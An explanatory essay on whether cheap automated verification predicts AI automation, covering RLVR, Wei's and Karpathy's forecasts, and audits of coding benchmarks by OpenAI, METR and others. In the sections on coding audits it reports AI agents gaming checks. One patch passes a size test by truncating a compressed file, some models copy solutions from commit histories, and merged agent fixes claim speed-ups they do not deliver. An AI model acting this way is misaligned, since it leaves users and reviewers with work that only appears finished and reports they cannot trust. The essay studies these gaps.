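# Passing a check and doing valuable work: what cheap verification shows about AI automation

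## What a verifier checks, and why forecasts of automation rest on it

A verifier is a procedure that takes a proposed solution to a task and returns a verdict or a score. Examples include a test suite that runs a program and reports which tests failed, the answer key to a mathematics exam, and software that checks a formal proof line by line. A task's verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a computer can check solutions to it. In the last two years, the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) have trained them heavily on tasks with good verifiers. Mathematics and programming, where such tasks are plentiful, have seen some of the fastest progress. Several researchers therefore forecast that AI will automate checkable tasks first, and then the jobs that consist mostly of them.

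A passed check shows that an answer met a stated test. Employers and customers pay for what the answer leads to, such as software that people use or a result that someone builds on. How well a forecast based on such checks predicts economic effects depends on how often passing answers lead to these outcomes.

### Practising against a check

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding the tries that go well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides which tries to reward. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the method under that name.

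In the version of the loop in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model gets a mathematics question whose answer the developers already know. It writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer inside a marked box. A short program compares the boxed answer with the key and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make rewarded attempts more likely, and the loop repeats with another question. The program never checks the reasoning, so a right answer reached through a bad argument earns the full reward.

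Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, adjusts the model by comparing several attempts at the same question. It measures how far each attempt's reward lies from the group's average, relative to the group's spread. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below, and the update pushes the model toward the two right attempts and away from the six wrong ones. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore emphasizes exploration, because the reward in RLVR is often less noisy than a human preference, but a positive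 reward may be rare on a hard task.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare responses and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Lambert and colleagues kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. This removes one source of error, because a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one remaining failure, the false pass, in which the check accepts a wrong solution, for example because the tests were weak. That seems too generous, because a verifier can also reject a correct solution. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) says that rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks. Even where outputs are objectively checkable, the reward usually captures "only a narrow notion of quality",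 according to the statistical survey.

How narrow a check is depends on the field. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists symbolic algebra programs and proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests (small automatic tests of one piece of a program) for code, database lookups for factual questions, and the final result for games. A proof checker examines every step of an argument, while a unit test runs a program only on the inputs the test's author thought of.

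It also matters when the check is available. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two situations that are often both called "verifiable". In the first, the problem a person wants solved comes with its own check, such as a programming task with tests, and a system can search by proposing a solution, running the check and improving the proposal. In the second, RLVR, the checks belong to training problems whose answers are already known, and the developers hope the skill carries over to new problems. A user who asks the trained model a new mathematics question may well get an answer that no program has checked. The model can write its own tests from the user's instructions, but Kim counts these as weak verification because they may not match the true standard of correctness.

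The method spread quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) dates the start of this spread to September 2024, when OpenAI released its "reasoning" model o1. By December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models, in a passage Willison quotes.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's forecast

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this practice into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. The code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, yet any layperson can quickly see whether the site is working. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Still others are harder to check than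 to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people in general. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make every later check easy.

Wei's law has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and whatever is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". (Another copy of the essay, which his blog prints below *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, has "verifier's rule" instead.) He breaks verifiability into five properties:

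1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, where a bare pass or fail could not.

Wei's main reason is that when a task has these properties, developers can update a network many times and each update carries a lot of signal. This is persuasive, and it fits the loop described above. He also argues that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have been easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers seldom adopt hard-to-check benchmarks,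 the list of solved ones is little evidence of how AI does on hard-to-check tasks.

The fourth property deserves more than the one line Wei gives it, because the law's scope depends on what "quality" means. If it means everything the eventual user cares about, a task is verifiable only when passing the check already means the work is valuable, so the law is hard to dispute but covers few tasks. If it means correctness on the problem as written, the law covers a great deal of programming and mathematics but doesn't address whether the solutions are worth having. The Instagram example needs the second reading, because a layperson can confirm in a few minutes that the pages load and the photographs appear, but this doesn't show whether anyone wants another Instagram.

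Wei's strongest case avoids this difficulty. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes candidate solutions, scores them automatically and refines the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. This problem has all five properties, and Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has them. As in Kim's first situation, the problem comes with its own check, and the score is what the mathematician cares about. The longer copy of the essay extends the claim to physical goals, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale, though building those systems could be most of the work.

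Four months after Wei, Karpathy made the claim about jobs explicit in *Verifiability*. He argues that anyone forecasting in the 1980s how computers would affect employment should have looked at specifiability, meaning whether a job consists of transforming information by a fixed procedure that a programmer can write down. Typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand were such jobs. With neural networks, developers instead state an objective, and an optimisation procedure searches for a program that scores well on it. Karpathy therefore argues that the most predictive feature of a task is now its verifiability, meaning how far an AI can "practice" it. For this, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

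Efficiency and rewardability roughly restate Wei's list. Resettability is an addition, and it matters for office work. A negotiation, unlike a chess game, can't be restarted once the client has heard the first offer. Karpathy writes that tasks that fail the conditions have to improve through generalisation from other training or through weaker means such as imitation. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with work that mixes real-world knowledge, context and common sense. His list of fast-moving tasks includes mathematics, code, anything like a puzzle with a correct answer and, more surprisingly, increasing the time people spend watching videos. A platform can measure viewing time precisely and train a system to increase it without knowing whether viewers were glad they watched.

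Karpathy has since qualified the thesis. At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in spring 2026, he attributed the uneven abilities of language models to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", according to the transcript in the firm's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). He gave the example of a model that can restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines but advises a person to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind. To illustrate the effect of what labs care about, he recalled that chess ability improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, largely, he believes, because someone at OpenAI had added a great deal of chess data. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a language model drafted and Karpathy published after reading it, describes the size of a jump in capability as roughly proportional to the product of verifiability,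 training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody has estimated those terms, but the formula implies that verifiability alone predicts less than the essay of November 2025 suggested.

### A forecast for every occupation

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, applied this idea to the whole US economy. They used a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate how feasible it would be to train an AI by reinforcement learning on each of the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, the US database of what each occupation involves. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, score zero. The rest are rated from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how a grader could verify the output, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. A task's score is the average of its eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An occupation's score is the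 average over its tasks, with more weight on those that O\*NET rates as important to the job.

Data entry keyers score highest on the index at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks at about 75. Dishwashers and stonemasons are among 47 occupations that score zero. Some jobs score very differently on older measures of whether a language model could speed up the work. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on those measures and high on the index, because instruments record the outcome of their work and software can simulate it. Chief executives and musicians score high on the older measures and low on the index.

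Two other language models gave almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of 0.97, but models that agree could still all be wrong. On tasks that don't require a body, the index has almost no correlation (−0.10) with an older measure based on human judgments, though the two address different questions. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that they measure exposure and expect actual automation to differ, and they name a comparison with observed adoption as a next step. None of their eight dimensions covers whether anyone wants the output. That omission is partly excusable for existing jobs, since an employer already pays for the work.

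The idea has reached legislators in a simpler form. Wu (2026) presented a set of slides, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, at a California state senator's town hall on the future of work in July 2026. Wu told the audience that "if it can be measured, it can be industrialized", and replaced the old division between routine and non-routine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work.

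### From a passed check to something of value

Software engineers have had a name for the missing part, validation, since the 1970s. Barry Boehm, who worked at the American engineering company TRW, defined verification by the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation by the question "Are we building the right product?" His *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) give guidance on both, to help teams find problems early, while they are still fairly easy to handle. A team verifies a product by comparing it with its specification. To validate it, the team has to go back to the customers, who may never have wanted what the specification describes.

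An automatic verifier does part of the first job. Between its verdict and any value lie four steps: the answer has to solve the stated problem, the stated problem has to be the one that the person who set it intended, that problem has to be worth solving, and someone has to use the result. The expected value of an answer that has passed its check is then roughly a product, less the cost of review:

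expected value = S × I × W × U − R

- S is the probability that an accepted answer really solves the problem as written, and every false pass lowers it.
- I is the probability that the problem as written matches the intended problem, including the requirements that nobody wrote down.
- W is what a solution to the intended problem is worth to the people who would use it, which depends on problem choice and so is largely settled before any solution exists.
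- U is the probability that somebody does use the result, for instance by merging the code into a product or building on the theorem.
- R is what people spend on reading, testing and deciding about the answer, and they pay it for bad answers as well as good ones.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The formula gives an answer that fails at any step a value of zero, which is lenient because a bug that reaches customers can do damage. It also leaves out the cost of producing the answer and any correct answers that the check rejected. As an invented example, if S is 0.9, I is 0.8 and U is 0.5, an accepted answer is worth 36% of W on average, before subtracting the cost of review. Raising S to 1 increases this only to 40%. If W is zero, the answer is worth nothing, whatever the other terms are.

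In the Instagram case, the layperson can check only part of S by looking, since the screen doesn't show how the site stores passwords. I depends on whether the client meant a site for a hundred friends or for a hundred million strangers. W is doubtful when people already have Instagram, and U is even more doubtful, because a photo-sharing site offers little to its first member.

Karpathy gives a smaller example of his own in the Sequoia transcript. He used coding agents to build MenuGen, an app that takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and adds pictures of the dishes. Customers logged in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched logins to payments by email address, so customers who used different addresses would not get their credits. This is a fault in I, because no one had thought to say that the addresses might differ, and a test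 that used one address throughout would pass. Karpathy later saw that a single request to Google's Gemini model could put the pictures straight onto the photograph, and concluded that MenuGen "shouldn't exist". W had collapsed, even though the code was no worse than before.

Wei's law bears mostly on S. Training against a check makes an answer more likely to solve the kind of problem the check covers, and makes such answers easy to produce in bulk. It has no direct effect on W or U, and R may grow as the number of answers does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat affordable human verification as a separate condition for automating a task. Wei seems aware of the issue in benchmarks. In an essay on what makes them succeed, he warns that researchers will not care deeply about one that tests something trivial, however hard it is for models.

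Those who forecast from verifiability still have good replies. The labs choose what to train on, and they have commercial reasons to build checks for work that people pay for. The "economic value" factor in Karpathy's product reflects this incentive. In many existing jobs, such as payroll, someone has already decided that the task matters and is waiting for the output, so W is known and U is close to 1. The set of checkable tasks can also grow. Karpathy told the Sequoia audience that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested that a council of language models could judge even writing. How far these replies support the forecasts is an empirical question that depends on the size of each term. When asked in the same conversation which human skills would gain in value, Karpathy answered that for now people must stay in charge of the specification, the judgment and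 the taste, while the agents fill in the blanks.

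## Work that passes its tests and still cannot be used

Software is a good field for measuring how often work that passes a check is usable. Programmers can check code quickly with automated tests, and open-source projects also have maintainers who decide in public whether to accept each change. Researchers can run the tests on a piece of AI-written code, have maintainers review the same code, and count how often the two results differ.

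### How a benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, draws its problems from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. People report faults in these projects in posts called issues. A developer who fixes a fault submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests, and a maintainer merges it or asks for more work. Each SWE-bench problem pairs one issue with the pull request that resolved it.

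OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark grades an AI agent's work. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It edits the files to produce a patch, without seeing the tests that will decide its score. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes on the human fix, so it should show whether the patch resolves the issue. The other set passes on both, so a failure there means the patch has broken something that used to work. The patch scores only if it passes every test in both sets.

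The procedure can wrongly accept a patch or wrongly reject one. A false pass typically happens because the tests never exercise the part that is wrong, and it makes a model look more capable than it is. A false rejection typically happens because the tests require some detail that isn't in the issue, so a patch that does what the issue describes fails anyway. This makes the model look less capable than it is and discards good work.

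OpenAI gives an example of a false rejection involving scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignores a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who used it. The benchmark's test requires that warning word for word, including the version number in which the setting would disappear. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion that the agent can't see. An agent fails the test if it makes `copy` work as users expect or prints a sensible warning in its own words.

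In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove faulty problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, flagging 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left too much unclear. OpenAI dropped every problem that any of its three reviewers had flagged as seriously faulty, 68.3% of the total, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise may come from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

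### Correct solutions that the tests refuse

The cleaned set still had many faults. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated the reason in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

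In one of these problems, the task is to make a tool that diagrams Python code use type hints, which are notes stating what kind of data a variable holds. The tests begin by importing `get_annotation`, a function the original developer happened to create, so a solution that does the same work under another name crashes before any test can run. Another problem concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often made the described fix and then failed the tests for the other two.

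About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all the others were sound, a model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. But models did solve some of the faulty problems. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI probed, from three companies, could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. They had evidently met this material in training, so a test that rejects correct work for lacking an unstated name favours models that remember the name.

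OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. A blog post from the software vendor Faros AI, *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, identifies hidden tests that are stricter than the task as the most common fault. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable and criticizes the benchmark for "testing the LLM's ability to read maintainers' minds". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied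 solutions from the projects' commit histories.

These audits partly support forecasts based on verifiability, since they show that tests miss some of what models can do. They also show how much work it takes to build a good verifier. Running the tests takes a computer a few minutes at most, but OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find out which tests were fair, and it still recommended a successor that it later judged to be broken.

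### Passing attempts that miss the task

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, attempts that pass the tests but don't do what the task asks. They collected 4,487 attempts by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. An AI agent listed the requirements in each task description, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote a new test for each suspected violation. It kept a test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent threw out tests that demanded something the description didn't ask for. An attempt counted as a false pass if at least one test survived.

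By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts, or 34.4%, were false passes. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. The false-pass rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks whose creators wrote new tests to avoid the weakness of inherited ones. Longer tasks have more requirements for a test author to miss, which may explain some of the difference.

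Some of the false passes are ordinary oversights. One DeepSWE task asks for a way to assign values to a stepped slice of a list, for instance to all its elements in reverse order. A patch that passed copies the values across one at a time, which works when they come from another list, as they always did in the benchmark's tests. But if a programmer tries to reverse the list [1, 2, 3] by assigning it to its own reversed slice, the patch overwrites the 3 before copying it, and the result is [1, 2, 1]. Another patch looks more like cheating. The tests checked that one compressed file was shorter than another, and the patch met this requirement by cutting off the end of the file, which left it in an invalid format.

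The 34.4% figure is rough, because the auditors are themselves AI models and may interpret a task description more strictly than a user would. A shortcut version of the method, which reuses the tests found for one attempt on other attempts at the same task, agreed with the full audit on only about half of the attempts that it rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that whether a patch counts as a false pass depends on how the auditor reads an unclear sentence.

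### Four maintainers and 296 patches

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be one that no maintainer would accept. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied how common this is in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study involved four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

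The AI patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue, and asked the maintainers to accept it or request changes as they would in normal work. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. Going by the counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

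METR's review differed from a normal one in two ways. Projects usually run automatic checks on every pull request, but these would not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this favours the AI patches.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions, so a raw acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so the rejections reflected disagreement about the last details rather than a judgment that the work was bad.

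METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%, meaning that the same reviewers accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers; the gap was 34.9 points without it. The standard error of the adjusted gap was 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the patches that had passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones. METR concludes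 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise.

METR assumed that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this one error hardly changed its results. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong, and METR did not choose its 31 patches at random.

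The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from one person's strictness. METR also checked whether maintainers grew harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either. (That check covers 329 reviews, more than the 312 that the other counts add up to, and METR doesn't explain the difference.)

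Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that held the benchmark record at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn the trend ran the other way. METR calls this evidence weak, and forecasters should not rely on it in either direction.

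METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
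| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR says the test-based time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is overstated roughly sevenfold. The exact ratio deserves little weight. Most SWE-bench problems take a person between a few minutes and an hour, so METR had to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate some of these horizons. Success also seems to fall only gradually as these tasks get longer, so even a moderate drop in success at every length greatly changes the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR considers the difference in level solid but says it can't draw a conclusion about the rate of growth.

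### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers recorded a main reason for all but a few refusals. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs. Some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but fell short on quality, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Patches that did not work or broke other code are false passes in the strict sense, since the tests should have caught them. Patches refused over quality are different, because they may completely solve the problem stated in the issue, which does not specify house style.

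The share of patches that the maintainers accepted barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Many patches went from failing the tests to falling short only on quality, so benchmark scores improved even though a maintainer would still have sent the work back. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was mostly in quality, which the tests hardly measure. GPT-5's code was notably lower in quality than that of the Anthropic models, although its test results were close to theirs.

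The comparison with Yao and colleagues is rough, because they studied a newer model and used a different kind of judge. But they refuted 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a far smaller share than the maintainers rejected. If both studies are about right, most of METR's gap comes from requirements that no one wrote into the issue but that a regular contributor would know. In the formula for expected value, these rejections lower I (the match with what was intended) or U (use), but not S (correctness).

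### Eighteen issues and one function

METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes such patches in more detail. It grew out of a trial in which experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, which surprised most people. METR took 18 issues from that trial, 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and 3 from hypothesis, a testing tool. Human developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted all 18, and METR ran the human developers' tests, which the agent never saw, on the results.

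The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. This is consistent with METR's separate estimate that the model succeeds on about half of tasks that take a person an hour, so the issues were not unusually hard. METR excluded the several runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

METR staff then read one attempt for each of 15 issues and judged it on five points: core function, the patch's own tests, documentation, formatting, and general code quality. None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each fell short on at least three points. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other weaknesses in the code. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed.

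These numbers are too small to show that passing patches are never mergeable. If a third of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none of them about one time in five, and the later study with maintainers found that many are mergeable. This study does show what working code still needs to become a finished contribution in a strict project.

One of the issues asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without damaging symbols such as emoji. One visible symbol may be stored as several characters. The family emoji joins separate emoji of its members, and an ordinary cutting function can split it. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, has to count whole visible symbols, which programmers call grapheme clusters. Positions start at zero, so if the text is a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, asking for everything from position 1 up to but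 not including position 2 must return the pizza. The human developer wrote 26 test cases in ten categories, including Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions and emoji with skin tones.

The agent's function passed all the tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human developer's. But the human developer counted visible symbols with a function already in the project, while the agent wrote its own code for this. The agent also added type checks on each input that METR considers redundant, and a line to handle a count of zero, which can never run because its counting method always returns at least one. The patch also had too few tests, incomplete documentation and formatting errors. METR estimated that a person could fix the whole patch in 15 minutes.

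METR estimated that the four patches that had passed would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the 1.3 hours a developer needed to do one of these issues from scratch. METR made this rough estimate by comparing the patches with the human versions, without asking the original developers. If it is about right, a patch that nobody can merge as it stands may still save most of the work. The formula for expected value undervalues such patches because it gives an unused answer a value of zero. The time a reviewer spends reading the patch and finding its faults reduces the saving.

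### Merged fixes that made nothing faster

Both METR studies use a reviewer's judgment as the standard of usable work, but in ordinary projects that standard can also fail. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software faster or use less memory. Ordinary tests are especially weak here because a slow program and a fast one can give the same answers. The researchers identified 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects from a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on.

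The researchers chose 30 merged fixes that had also changed a test and measured their effect on speed. For each fix, they built the software from before and after the change, ran the same operation on inputs of three sizes, and repeated every measurement 12 times. A fix passed if the new version was at least 5% faster, the difference was statistically significant, and it reached any speed-up claimed in its description. Eighteen of the 30 passed. Three were faster but fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower than the old code.

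The tests that came with the fixes could rarely have shown the difference. SWE-bench requires some tests to fail on the old code, since a test that passes before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix did anything. In 28 cases the new tests would run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow. In a proposed fix for the build tool rsbuild, the agent added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The unfixed function already did this in about 41 millionths of a second, so it could have become 2,000 times slower without failing the test.

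Qi and colleagues generated further tests for the lines changed by the 30 merged fixes and found that 14 of the fixes had altered the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a Java library replaced a plain search through a list with a faster method that missed a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order. Another, in a library that controls access rights, could let a failed condition on a junior role block a permission that the role should have inherited.

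People who run a coding agent under their own account usually merge its work themselves, often within minutes, so a merge doesn't always mean that someone looked closely at the code. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws pictures of sound, merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening the pull request. The fix was supposed to store the frequency data so that the program would not have to recalculate it when the user zoomed in. The code checks whether it has stored data for the current recording, but it never saves which recording the data belongs to, so the check fails each time and the program repeats the calculation.

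The sample of 30 is small, and the researchers picked fixes that they could rebuild and time on their own machines, so the share that did what they claimed may not hold for all merged fixes. Still, the 18 successes show that many such changes do work as claimed. For forecasting, though, the study shows that counting merged pull requests instead of passed tests does not solve the problem with benchmarks. A merge is a demanding standard under the METR study's conditions, where reviewers were paid, could earn a bonus for careful reviews and were not shown who had written the code. In daily practice, it may mean only that the owner trusted the agent. In the formula, a change can have U = 1 and S = 0, which makes it worth nothing.

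### What better prompting and newer models might change

METR claims, based on its maintainer study, that a reader who takes a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues will overestimate how useful the model is. It doesn't claim that the models lack the ability to write mergeable code, because the agents had a single attempt, while human developers normally receive comments and revise their work. METR also made no special effort to prompt the agents well, and it thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems with quality and project standards.

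The faults in the emoji function do seem easy to fix with one more round of comments. But the August 2025 study gives some reason to doubt that better prompts would prevent such faults, at least for the model it used. METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, which told it to run the project's formatting checks and to include the code it had used for testing. Three of the four passing patches still had formatting problems, and all four had too few tests. The agent's software was basic, though, and METR expects that more elaborate tools or worked examples from the project could do better. Somebody also has to write the comments for a second round, unless another AI model can do that reliably.

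The maintainer study's findings also depend on its choice of projects. It covers three mature libraries with hundreds of contributors, which need strict rules on documentation and style because many strangers will read and change the code for years. A small company that wants a script for its own use needs much less, and a patch that passes good tests may be usable there as it is. The three projects' standards may also shift as agents write and review more of the code. METR raises the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less when AI systems maintain the software, but considers this somewhat unlikely, since tidy code helps anyone who works on a large project.

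The newest model in the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The study appears not to have been repeated with models released in 2026. The evidence from Yao and colleagues covers 2026 models, but it concerns whether patches meet the task description, not whether a maintainer would want them. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to the developer blog Hyrax (2026), Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task turning their judgment into written criteria for a mergeable change. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest part of the benchmark, at 13.4%.

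The score measures how well patches meet criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. The maintainers did not review each patch, so the score does not show that they would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests, as Hyrax concludes. Results on the hardest tasks are also weak evidence about ordinary issues, on which the same model would presumably do much better. The result does suggest that, on hard enough tasks, a leading model in mid-2026 still had difficulty meeting the requirements maintainers care about. METR could find out whether the gap on everyday issues has narrowed since 2025 by sending the same four people a new set of patches.

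## When the problem as written is not the problem that was meant

A formal proof checker is much stricter than a test suite, because it accepts an argument only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. But it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the mathematician meant, so a proof can pass and still be useless. Since late 2025, AI systems have produced several valid proofs of the wrong theorem.

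### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, supplies definitions of objects such as prime numbers and graphs. A user writes the statement in Lean and puts the word `sorry` where the proof should go. A person or an AI system then replaces `sorry` with a proof, and a program called the kernel checks it.

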